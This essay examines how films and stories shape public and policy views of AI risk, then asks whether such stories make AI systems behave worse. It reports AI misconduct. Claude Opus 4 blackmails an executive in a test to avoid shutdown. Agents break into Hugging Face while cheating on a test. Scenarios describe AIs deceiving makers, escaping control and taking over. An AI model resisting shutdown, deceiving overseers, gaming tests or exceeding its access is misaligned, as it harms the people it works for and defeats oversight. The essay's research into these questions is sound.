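This describes Kurzweil well, but it explains the hope better than the fear, because the argument that AI might take over includes no promise of paradise for those who believe it. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that both the hope and the fear grow out of anxiety. The fear probably came closest to religion in "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post. Readers soon compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the safer bet. None of the main arguments that AI might take over depends on the basilisk.

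Knowing exactly where an idea came from wouldn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake with its tail in its mouth, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it. An idea's origin matters more when the idea has no other support, so someone who believes in killer robots only because she has seen so many on screen should reconsider.

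### Who gains from it?

Grba describes one way companies can profit from the fear. They warn that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at most intellectual tasks, could be catastrophic, and then argue that only established firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. The same companies keep most of their advanced work secret, so outsiders can't check the controls. Sam Altman did propose a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and a licence would probably burden a small competitor more than it would OpenAI.

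Heffernan looks at who paid for the research. In 1994 the Extropy Institute had only about 300 members, who hoped that technology would let people live forever. Nick Bostrom broke away from these "extropians" in 1998 and tried to win academic respect for similar ideas. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose backers included Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Heffernan concludes that a small group of men with very rich supporters gained great influence over how people talk about AI.

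But warnings of AI catastrophe can also work against AI companies' business interests. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made companies liable for some of the harm those models caused. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. If the large AI companies were simply using talk of catastrophe for their own benefit, they would have had less reason to oppose a bill based on it.

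Bareis and colleagues use the same bill as an example of how stories of catastrophe shape policy and create political "lock-in", in which early decisions make it hard to change course later, but the bill was vetoed, so it is weak evidence of lock-in. They also say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. This is hard to accept, since Andreessen has called such fears irrational and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Their European examples are better. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and a year later Bengio became chair of a group drafting the Commission's code of practice for AI.

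When someone gains from a claim, people have a reason to check it carefully, but the claim may still be true. Insurance companies profit from the fear of fire, for example, and fire is a real danger. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who think the danger from AI is serious, decline to say whether sceptics have hidden motives. Both sides would be sensible to follow their example.

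Heffernan's psychological claim is harder to test because, like Niels Wilde's argument that people who fear AI are really afraid of themselves, it would fit almost any fear. It does suggest that people who worry about rogue machines will avoid discussing the harm AI already does. But Bengio, one of her examples, chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which discusses doctors losing their skills as well as machines escaping control.

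A better version of the complaint is that attention is limited. Bareis and colleagues argue that time spent on a distant catastrophe is taken from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody has to choose, because work on safe machines helps with both. That is sometimes true. A law that lets outsiders inspect a company's models, for example, could expose discrimination as well as dangerous behaviour. But ministers have limited time, so they still have to choose which issues to work on.

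Exaggerated fear could also lead people to give up their freedom. Grba describes a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers how to protect civilisation from very dangerous inventions. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI and human "freedom officers" watch for trouble. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a tyrant. If the danger were imaginary, people would have surrendered much of their autonomy to a system resembling the machine rule they feared, and gained nothing in return.

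### Is the argument false?

Heffernan contrasts talk of AI risk with climate science, which has spent decades measuring what fossil fuels do and testing explanations. She says that in AI, fiction often takes the place of proof. The contrast is fair up to a point, because nobody can measure how often superintelligent machines destroy civilisations. But researchers can test some of the premises in the case for AI risk. For example, computer records from the attack on Hugging Face support the claim that a system may pursue a narrow goal by means its makers never wanted.

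Heffernan also makes the 2023 statement sound more like a film plot than it is. She describes it as a warning that a superintelligent AI might evolve, outsmart humans and turn against us. The one-sentence statement doesn't mention superintelligence or rebellion, although the Center's website lists rogue AI as a threat.

Grba argues that software designed to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to invent the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. This is a good objection to Skynet, but it misses the argument from instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power only as a means to its goal. Grba also complains that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible and never explains how it would come about, but Bostrom's book discusses several routes, including brain implants, which Bostrom thought unlikely to work. Grba is right, though, that describing a route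 doesn't show that anyone will reach superintelligence by it.

He adds that nobody has defined intelligence precisely, which he thinks undermines most predictions about AI and makes them unfit as a basis for policy. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that ignorance is a poor reason to stop worrying. But it doesn't justify confidence that disaster is coming, either. Both sides would do better to predict particular abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, because people can test these without defining intelligence.

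The review by Bareis and colleagues offers more systematic evidence. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic publications for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 papers and kept 81, each of which was read by at least two of the three authors. Many of the papers define dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and some assume without evidence that machines will acquire these. Many also give numerical estimates. One estimates the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 0.05% if developers rely on language-based agents, and another gives a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years. Bareis and colleagues say that such figures make guesses look objective and make their authors look like experts. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, money and politics that any powerful AI would depend on.

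These are real faults, and anyone who thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious should take the criticism seriously. But the search was bound to find dramatic papers, because it looked for dramatic phrases. It also missed much technical research, which computer scientists often publish outside the journals in these databases. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't include every view in the field. Above all, a conclusion can be true even if some arguments for it are weak. They say that predictions that AI will get out of control can be neither proven nor disproven, so they would need a separate argument to show that the danger is implausible. Thorstad, one of the few authors they praise, offers one. He argues that research is becoming less productive and that hardware will run into physical limits, so AI may not improve itself as fast as Good expected.

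### Reasoning from films

Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about the influence of films long before most of these critics did. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he says that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 write in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* that he had already named the mistake of generalizing from fiction in a 2003 talk. According to a summary that MinibearRex (2011) quotes in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, writers invent and select events to suit a story, so the events are not a representative sample of anything.

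A forecaster who is unsure whether a machine will obey can say there is a 70% chance it will, but a screenwriter has to choose one outcome, and the audience sees only that one. People who know Skynet is fictional may still start from it when they imagine a dangerous AI, and then change too few of the details.

People who find AI risk ridiculous shouldn't treat fiction as evidence either. The plot of *The Terminator*, however absurd, is not evidence about whether machines will attack us. Nor do Asimov's stories prove that simple rules for robots would fail, since he made the rules fail to create a plot.

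Stories can still contain good arguments. In "With Folded Hands", serving people conflicts with protecting them. Readers can check that this conflict is real using examples from their own lives, and the humanoids' conquest of whole planets is no further evidence for it.

Some researchers worry that the association with films is itself dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger, lists social conditions that would make a catastrophe more likely. These include reckless races between developers and a failure to discuss the danger properly. People might not take the danger seriously enough because it sounds like entertainment. Critch and Krueger quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who feared that a public used to Hollywood disasters would be hard to persuade that real ones could happen. They also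 suggest that sensational press coverage had discouraged some academics from studying the subject.

Critch and Krueger offer little evidence of how much this embarrassment mattered, and they give other reasons for the lack of research, including computer scientists' habit of writing only about the benefits of their work. The embarrassment had probably faded by 2023, when many leading scientists signed the statement on extinction. Critch and Krueger also warn against alarmism, because people stop listening after too many false warnings. Their remedy was to set the films aside and use "more deliberate and analytical methods". Since then, some of the best-known writers on AI risk have published stories of their own.

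### Two stories by people who fear AI

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, much of it told month by month. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system to help build the next. Chinese spies steal one of the models. In October 2027 the public learns that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, appears to be deceiving its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

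The scenario then has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and a later system makes a secret bargain with its Chinese rival, waits until robots can run the economy, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and humanity survives. But a small committee controls the world's most powerful AI, so most people still have little say in their future.

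*AI 2027* uses some familiar conventions, including spies and a single decisive vote. However, its AI doesn't suddenly become conscious, and there is no final battle, because the AI cooperates until nobody can stop it. The scenario also includes much of what Bareis and colleagues found missing from academic papers, such as chip supply and rivalry between governments.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a shorter story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work overnight on famous mathematical problems. Sable makes plans that Galvanic doesn't notice and gets a copy of itself out of the company's control. It later releases a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment and labour, and in the end nobody survives.

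### Why detail persuades

Each added detail makes a story like this easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance of reaching the ending by that route is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A reader who accepts every step may still feel that the ending is nearly certain.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that experts make this kind of mistake. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, though a break after an invasion can't be more likely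 than a break for any reason. The forecasters found the break easier to believe when the invasion gave them a reason for it.

The result is different if the steps depend on each other, and treating connected steps as independent can make almost any future look improbable. A company that has already used AI to speed up its research, for example, is more likely to do so again. Suppose the first step has a 90% chance, and each of the other nine has a 98% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all ten happen is then about 75%.

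Different stories can also end in an AI takeover. If there were twenty routes to a takeover, each with a 2% chance, and at most one could happen, the chance of a takeover would be 40%, even though each story would be 98% likely to be false. So we can infer little about the probability of a takeover from the low probability of *AI 2027* as written. But writers can easily invent more routes, and each one needs its own evidence.

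Some arguments for AI risk have this problem without being stories. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his premises and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Dividing the argument up helps readers see where they disagree, although the result is only as reliable as his guesses. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the objection that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events, any of which might not happen. One of their reasons is that AI already does harm, which is true, but present harm doesn't make the later events in the chain more likely.

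### How the authors defend their stories

*AI 2027* says that a concrete scenario makes its team notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and compares this to the way armed forces rehearse wars that may never happen. The team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, after running about 25 exercises in which people played the parts of companies and governments. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios. At publication, Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the crucial advances was 2028, so he thought they would more likely than not come later than in the story.

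They published separate forecasts with ranges of probability, which partly answers Yudkowsky's old complaint about fiction. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" showed that one of their models would predict very rapid progress from widely different starting points, because they had chosen a curve that shot upwards within a few years. They accepted some of the criticism and revised the model. The fault is close to what Bareis and colleagues complain about, but titotal could find it only because the forecasters had published their assumptions.

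Yudkowsky and Soares instead defend Sable's story as only one way things might go. They expect the real events to be different but are confident about the ending. They argue that someone playing chess against a far stronger program can't predict its moves but can predict that she will lose.

This protects the book from the objection that ten uncertain steps are unlikely to all happen, but it also means that the story can't support the conclusion. The comparison with chess works only if the machine is far more capable than everyone trying to stop it and wants something incompatible with human survival. Thorstad and other critics dispute both points. The book argues for them in other chapters, but a reader convinced mainly by the Sable story has done what Yudkowsky's own essay calls generalising from fictional evidence.

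### AI 2027 against events

A dated scenario like *AI 2027* has a clear advantage over *The Terminator* because people can check its predictions. Early in 2026, its own team graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, and that most of the other predictions were on track. For instance, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of repairing software by the middle of 2025, but the best score that summer was about 75%. If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the committee would vote on Agent-4 in early 2029 instead of October 2027.

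This is a respectable result for such detailed predictions, though the authors were marking their own work. It also mostly tests the easiest part of the forecast, because the predictions for 2025 mainly continued existing trends in test scores, spending and computing power. The most important claims are that AI will greatly speed up its own development, that the resulting systems will have goals nobody intended, and that they will be able to hide those goals and win. The 2025 result gives readers some reason to trust the authors' judgement, but it can't confirm any of those claims.

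### Commissioning better futures

Some campaigners have tried to change the kind of story people tell. In 2022, the year before it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to imagine the world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The rules required a future that was good to live in and had no major wars or catastrophes. Teams wrote a history of the years leading up to 2045 and short stories about daily life in that world, and explained how governments made decisions and how AI had changed this.

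A lot of science fiction would be better if it answered that last question. The humanoids, Colossus and the autopilot of *WALL-E* leave people with almost no political life, whereas an entrant had to explain who was in charge and why the machines hadn't replaced them. Writing such a story can show that an attractive idea is vague or that two good aims conflict, but not that the future it describes is likely, because the rules excluded bad endings.

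The Institute has also backed frightening stories. The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), made with Stuart Russell, shows swarms of tiny drones that recognise their victims' faces and kill them. *Artificial Escalation* (2023) shows AI in military command systems helping to start a nuclear war. In both films, people have chosen to give machines the power to kill, and both were meant to win support for limits on such weapons.

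## Do these stories change what the public and governments think about AI?

Frightening films may change people's minds about AI less than both campaigners and critics of regulation believe. The campaigners behind *Slaughterbots* were counting on the film to change minds, and many critics of AI regulation complain that *The Terminator* has already turned the public against useful technology. But plenty of people watch films in which machines destroy the world and still use chatbots.

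The evidence varies widely in quality. A single survey can show how many people fear AI and whether science fiction viewers fear it more than others do, but not what caused the fear. Researchers learn more by interviewing the same people twice, because they can see whether heavy viewers changed their minds more than everyone else. Only an experiment that randomly assigns what people see can separate the effect of a story from the kind of person who likes it. But experimenters can vary a label, a picture or an article much more easily than the films people watch over a lifetime.

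### What the surveys found

"Scary Robots" (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, reports a nationally representative survey of the British public about Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears for AI. In the survey, 42% of people gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. Only two of the eight ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would lengthen life, caused more excitement than concern. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, worried people more than they excited them. The survey can't show that anyone learned to fear these ideas from fiction, because people may have found the ideas themselves worrying when an interviewer presented them.

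For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues at Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people online in eight countries in July 2019. Films and television shows were where 40% had learned about AI, compared with 45% for social media, 42% for television reports and 13% for using products that contained AI. When asked what feelings AI brought to mind, between 30% and 33% of people in Canada, Australia, France and the United States gave a worried answer, compared with 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India.

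The countries differ in many ways, so Hollywood may not explain the gap, although one American respondent did ask whether nobody watched films, since this always ends badly. South Korea had the highest density of robots in the world, and South Koreans often mentioned voice assistants and smart homes, so AI may have seemed more ordinary to them. Survey panel members in India are known for giving answers they think will please, which could make the country look more positive about AI than it is.

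Surveys in the US and Britain show growing concern about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 37% in 2021. The share of Britons who put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to YouGov figures in New Humanist.

Films are a poor explanation for such a quick change. *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old by 2023, and new films about AI come out most years. But millions of people had recently tried ChatGPT, and famous scientists had begun talking about extinction. The old films might have helped by giving people a ready picture of what the scientists meant, but we can't tell from a poll whether they did.

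### Do films cause the fear?

If a survey found that people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of AI, that wouldn't show that the films caused the fear. People who already fear AI might seek out films about it, or might better remember which ones they have seen. Something else, such as age or interest in technology, might also affect both what people watch and what they fear.

A background difference of this kind can even make films look reassuring. In a hypothetical group of 100 men and 100 women, 60 of the men and 20 of the women watch a lot of science fiction. The films have no effect on anyone, and 20% of the men and 40% of the women fear AI however much they watch. Among the 80 heavy viewers, 12 men and 8 women fear AI, or 25%. Among the other 120 people, 8 men and 32 women do, or 33%. Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for sex would conclude that science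 fiction reduces fear of AI.

It is also hard to find people with no exposure to these films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Researchers can compare people who have seen many of these films with people who have seen few, but they can't compare our society with one that never made such films.

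Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) got closer to an answer in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* by surveying a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. In the first round, they asked what came to mind when people thought of AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 13% of answers mentioned AI going wrong, for example by taking over the world, spying on people or destroying jobs. Heavy viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention such dangers.

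The amount of science fiction people watched also did not predict how their support for AI changed between the two rounds, but how often they followed technology news did. On a five-point scale, people who followed such news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI than people who rarely did. This may be because news stories at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a threat (55% against 33%).

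Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Watching more of it was associated with growing support for AI among people who also followed technology news, and with falling support among people who often talked about technology but ignored the news. Perhaps people rely on reporters and friends to interpret films. But all the combinations that Brewer and colleagues tested explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes. The study also covered only six months, so it would miss the influence of The Terminator on someone who saw it at twelve and has held the same opinion of AI ever since.

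### What experiments add

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing on the politics site Good Authority, describe how they tested this accusation in 2018 on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Before asking about the weapons, the researchers asked half the sample which science fiction films they had seen, to bring the films to mind. They asked the other half about films afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference to answers about the weapons across the whole sample.

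The reminder did strengthen opposition among people who had seen a lot of science fiction, who also opposed the weapons more than other people did. Their greater opposition is another correlation, since nobody had assigned them the films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the order of the questions didn't depend on what people liked to watch. But the effect appeared only in a small part of the sample, where chance results are common. If it is real, mentioning a film changes the opinions only of people who already know such films well.

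Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the label made no difference to public support for a ban. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had rather than creating one, though she thought the label did affect how the press covered the campaign.

Pictures may have more effect when they match the text they accompany. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which some people saw pictures of menacing machines, including Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, and others saw pictures of friendly helper robots. They also read a text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing picture with the text about danger, and highest among those who saw a friendly picture with the text about progress.

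Nonfiction can change people's views of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The results were about 147,000 times more probable if the average view of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change.

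The result was inconclusive for the fear that people would lose control of AI, even though most of the films are about that fear. The study also had no comparison group for these 97 readers. They answered the same question about society before and after reading alarming articles, so they could easily have guessed how the researchers expected their answers to change. Nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted.

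The main part of the experiment tested something else that critics often blame, describing machines as if they were people. Another 718 participants read neutral articles about AI. One version of each article used human terms, for instance by saying that nobody understands how language models think and make decisions, and the other version avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to what people thought about AI. This counts against the theory that science fiction frightens people by teaching them to talk about machines as minds. But reading a few pages of altered wording is a weak substitute for watching a two-hour film with a talking computer like HAL.

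A Hungarian review of the research, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that the effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context. The results fit that description, but they don't rule out an effect that builds up over years, which nobody could detect in an experiment lasting less than an hour.

### *WarGames* and *Mission: Impossible*

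Films might still affect policy if someone with the power to change it watches them. Two popular anecdotes each describe an American president who saw a film at Camp David and then changed the government's policy on computers.

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games accidentally dials into a military computer. He nearly starts a nuclear war, because a machine has replaced the officers who launch the missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyber war. Ronald Reagan saw the film the day after it opened. At a meeting the next week, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the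 security of government computers.

*WarGames* led the president to ask whether outsiders could break into computers remotely, which experts had known for years was possible. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that computers with remote access were open to such break-ins. The film's writers consulted him, so his warning reached the president through the film sixteen years later. Real break-ins also drew attention to the risk. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of teenage hackers from Milwaukee who had entered dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. When Congress was working on its first computer crime law in 1984, a House committee report described the film's portrayal of automatic dialling as realistic.

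*WarGames* was therefore partly responsible for the timing of American computer security policy, but it did not lead to any policy on machines that override human decisions. The directive and the law dealt with intruders, although the military in the film made the worse mistake by giving a computer control of the missiles.

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity escapes its makers' control and tricks a Russian submarine into destroying itself. Biden watched the film at Camp David, and in October 2023 he signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety tests to the government. The link between the two comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been concerned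 about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

Biden was already concerned about AI when the film opened in July 2023. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. Reed also said that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard what voice-cloning software could do. The film may have strengthened Biden's interest, but we can explain everything in the order without it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

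### Too much fear or too little?

People who oppose strict regulation say that films push governments towards bad policy. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues that constant dystopian stories encourage heavy regulation based on hypothetical worst cases and distract people from more immediate problems. A law-review version of the argument criticises proposals to pause the development of advanced AI or to license it. A pause could be hard to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and licensing might stifle innovation and make the industry less competitive. On this view, policymakers should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before adopting either measure.

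A pause or a licence could have these drawbacks whether or not films had influenced its supporters. The argument about fiction also assumes that films changed public opinion and that public opinion then changed the law. The experiments give little support to the first claim. As for the second, the United States made most of the famous films about killer machines, yet California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked Biden's order. If the films make governments more likely to regulate AI, the effect is not very strong.

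Official documents sometimes refer to fiction. De Cooman and Petit (2023) observe in *Asimov for Lawmakers* that many emerging AI laws mention Asimov's Three Laws, although his stories describe how the Laws fail. The European Parliament began a February 2017 resolution on robotics with references to Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. It then said that Asimov's Laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because the Laws can't be converted into machine code. But the resolution wasn't binding, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't mention Asimov.

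Governments may pay more attention to comparisons with real history than to fiction. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine argues that stories drive AI policy, but her main examples come from the Cold War. In 2016 and 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go. China soon published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. American writers began to describe an AI cold war, and an official commission used the same comparison in 2021. Boine thinks the comparison made restrictions on trade with China seem natural and cooperation on AI safety seem naive.

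It is hard to know how much the comparison mattered, because the two countries had other reasons to compete. But Boine can point to officials who used it while recommending policies, which is better evidence than critics who blame *The Terminator* for regulation usually have.

Critch and Krueger had the opposite worry, that films make a real danger look silly. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes a jibe by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided people concerned with AI safety into those with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Such jokes let people dismiss an argument without answering it, but the polls suggest that the public has become more concerned anyway.

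### Skynet in the news

Journalists turned to the films again in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an Associated Press article (WTOP, 2026) described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July. The attack had ended nine days earlier, so the label refers to the public alarm rather than the attack itself. The article opens by remarking that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, did warn us. It then says that the films' Skynet is not at hand and that Cameron reportedly got his idea from a fever dream.

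The label is easy to remember, but it suggests a machine that becomes self-aware and decides to kill, whereas these agents were trying to cheat in a test. The article also describes the question of what happens if the machine breaks out as "Frankensteinian". That question fits the agents better than the novel, because Victor Frankenstein never locks his creature up.

The article also reports that a Reddit user had earlier announced Skynet's arrival after learning about Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine each target independently. Critics of Lavender object to how an army uses a machine that works as intended, whereas the agents in July did something their developers had not intended. Calling both Skynet hides this difference, and a better off switch would not protect people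 whom an army has wrongly listed as targets.

A film title can also be harmless shorthand. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, used the term "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of weapons that could make life-and-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. The name probably helped him get attention, but his point would be just as good without it.

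In September 2026, after warnings from people who had worked at AI companies, three radio journalists discussed killer machines in NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*. Scott Detrow said *The Terminator* had made it clear that if you give AI too much power, it will seize control and come to kill you. Detrow was treating the plot as a forecast, the mistake Yudkowsky complained about in 2007.

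Science reporter Geoff Brumfiel chose *Ex Machina*. He said that viewers realise only in the last moments that they have never known what the robot was thinking. This reminded him of the strange messages that the agents at Hugging Face had sent each other while carrying out an attack nobody had asked for. He was comparing one feature of the film and the event, and listeners can check the comparison against the published reports. He added that he didn't know that we were headed for the *Terminator* scenario just yet.

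## Do stories about hostile AI make AI systems behave worse?

Companies train AI systems on text that includes scripts, plot summaries and reviews of films about hostile machines. If a system learns from this text how an AI behaves, it might behave that way itself, so the stories could help cause the behavior they warn about.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. It becomes an assistant only in post-training, when developers teach it to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a sea captain's diary to a lawyer's letter. When told that it is an AI, it draws on whatever it has learned about AIs. Much of that comes from novels and films, but some comes from news reports and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. In March 2025,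 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that such text could lead models to behave like the AIs it describes, which he called "self-fulfilling misalignment".

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports a small experiment in which a model took on a role from a description. Researchers trained the model on statements including that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident while Anthropic was training Claude 4. The model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of that research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. This case supports Turner's idea, although the transcripts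 came from a scientific study rather than science fiction.

Turner told Transformer that the problem is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He finds it suspicious that misbehaviour in AI systems so closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, but they may also just have been correct, or researchers may mostly find the behaviour they look for.

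### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

The best-known case is a test that Anthropic published in 2025. In the scenario, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the model down. The emails also reveal that he is having an affair, which the model can threaten to expose. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Models from other companies also behaved badly in tests of this kind. The researchers designed the scenario to encourage blackmail, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude would resort to it in ordinary use.

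In May 2026 Anthropic said the main source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

The reasoning that models wrote down during the test suggests a different explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account of Anthropic's work, includes a sample in which a model starts from its assigned goal of serving American interests, reasons that a shutdown would prevent this, and decides to use the affair as leverage. This looks like instrumental convergence, and a machine that had never encountered a story about AI might reason in the same way. A science fiction writer argued in a comment on Transformer's article that machines in stories resist being switched off because that is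 a reasonable thing for them to do, so real systems could resemble them without copying them.

But a model imitating a fictional AI would probably write much the same thing, since HAL also explains that its mission is too important to give up. So we can't tell from the written reasoning which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to change the text a model learns from and see whether its behaviour changes.

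### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was far smaller than the leading systems. The main stage of pretraining used 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a second stage used another 50 billion.

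The researchers trained four models. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of words to find documents about AI and replaced them with other documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chose badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

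The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from texts about AI safety. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who evaluate it. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 were on topics the researchers had left out of the documents, to test whether what the models had learned carried over.

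The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The last column shows the results after post-training, when the researchers also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Covered topics | Held-out topics | Covered topics, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
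| Misaligned AI added in the second stage only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

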